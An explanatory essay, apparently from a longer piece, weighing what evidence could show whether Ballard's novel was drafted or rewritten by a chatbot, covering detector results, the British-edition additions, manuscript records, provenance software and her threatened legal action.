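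Rewriting and drafting are much harder to tell apart, because the model writes most of the sentences in both. Incidental details are probably the best clue. A human draft contains small facts that nobody would put in an outline, and many of them would survive a rewrite. A model working from an outline would have to invent such facts and would tend to choose generic ones. The vividness of Turtle, the homeless man, fits both, since Ballard could have given him more detail than any other character in either a draft or an outline.

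Continuity errors such as Gia's forgotten illness don't help much in telling whether a model drafted the book or rewrote Ballard's draft, because a model could make such errors while drafting and would keep hers while rewriting. Misspellings are slightly more useful, since they probably mark passages that the model never touched or that somebody changed afterward.

The 22 percent of the text that Pangram did not call AI-generated is also worth examining. If those passages form whole chapters, someone most likely put the manuscript through a chatbot in pieces and skipped some. If they are scattered, a person may have revised the output by hand, or the detector may have missed them. The report that Spero posted in January should show roughly where they are.

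The additions to the British edition are a better test of Ballard's account. According to McIlroy, they are a section called "Before: Beverly's Story" and the short story "Harold". He removed them from his file before Pangram scanned it, so the 78.4 percent doesn't cover them. Ballard blames the editing of the self-published edition, so if she wrote the additions after that, without the acquaintance's help, they should show how she writes when nobody puts her work through a chatbot. They appeared in November 2025, before the accusation was widely known, when she had little reason to disguise her style.

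A clear difference between the additions and the rest of the book, in both style and detector score, would support her account. If the styles matched and the detector flagged both parts, her account would be harder to believe, though the detector might be wrongly flagging her natural style. The test would be weaker if "Harold" turned out to be an old story, or if Wildfire's editors had edited the new material more heavily than the old.

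### Records that could settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be the manuscript Ballard sent to the acquaintance and the one she got back, because comparing them would show how much of the wording had changed. If nine-tenths of Ballard's sentences survived, the acquaintance could not be responsible for most of the disputed prose. If hardly any survived, and the first manuscript was in a plainer style, that would largely confirm Ballard's account.

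An email with the manuscript attached would be better evidence than a file from her own computer, because the mail provider also records when she sent it, while a file's date is easy to change. A version history, the log of every change that programs such as Google Docs keep, would show whether the text grew sentence by sentence or arrived in large blocks. Large blocks alone would not prove AI use, since writers also paste from their own notes.

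None of this would show what Ballard knew. The best evidence of that would be her messages with the acquaintance and any invoice describing the work. If the acquaintance used a chatbot, the chat history might contain the instructions, which would show whether someone asked for corrections, a rewrite or new scenes.

Both published editions came after the acquaintance edited the novel, so comparing them shows what Wildfire changed but not who worded the original. A copy from before that editing would be much more useful, if an early reader still has one.

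Other accused authors have offered records of this kind. Falade cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages, but still lost the deal. The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who also denies using AI, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

Technical traces can also be inconclusive. Before the Canadian publisher Boréal dropped a prizewinning novelist in October 2026, an outside analysis found AI-related markers in some files' metadata, the information a program stores about a document. According to *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026) from Entangled Text, a news page run by a seller of AI writing software, the publisher still could not establish exactly how AI had been used.

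Several companies now sell software that records an author's typing and stores time-stamped fingerprints of each draft. This can't help with a book that already exists. Spero himself also points out in 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED article, that a person can type out a chatbot's text word for word and the software will record it as writing. Old emails between Ballard and the acquaintance would be more convincing, because neither of them would have written those with this dispute in mind.

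Ballard has not published any drafts or messages. The Drey Dossier's *The Shy Girl AI Scandal Is Way Worse* says its author has spoken with her several times, but it includes no drafts or messages either and calls the question of whether she used AI irrelevant. A lawyer might well have told Ballard to keep her evidence private until a case was over, so the fact that she hasn't published any is only weak evidence against her.

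### The legal action

In March, Ballard told the Times that she was "pursuing legal action" and could not go into detail because of it. Accounts of her statement generally interpret this as action against the acquaintance. No outlet appears to have reported a lawsuit by early December 2026. A Chinese summary of WIRED's November article still describes her as seeking legal action and mentions no filing.

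That does not mean she has dropped it. Ballard has said she could not afford a professional editor, and a lawsuit usually costs far more. The two sides may also be negotiating privately, or may already have settled.

A lawsuit against the acquaintance would be the most likely way for the decisive records to become public. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which here could include the manuscript files, the messages and any chatbot history. The acquaintance's lawyers could ask for Ballard's drafts and chatbot accounts. A private settlement would probably keep all of these records out of public view.
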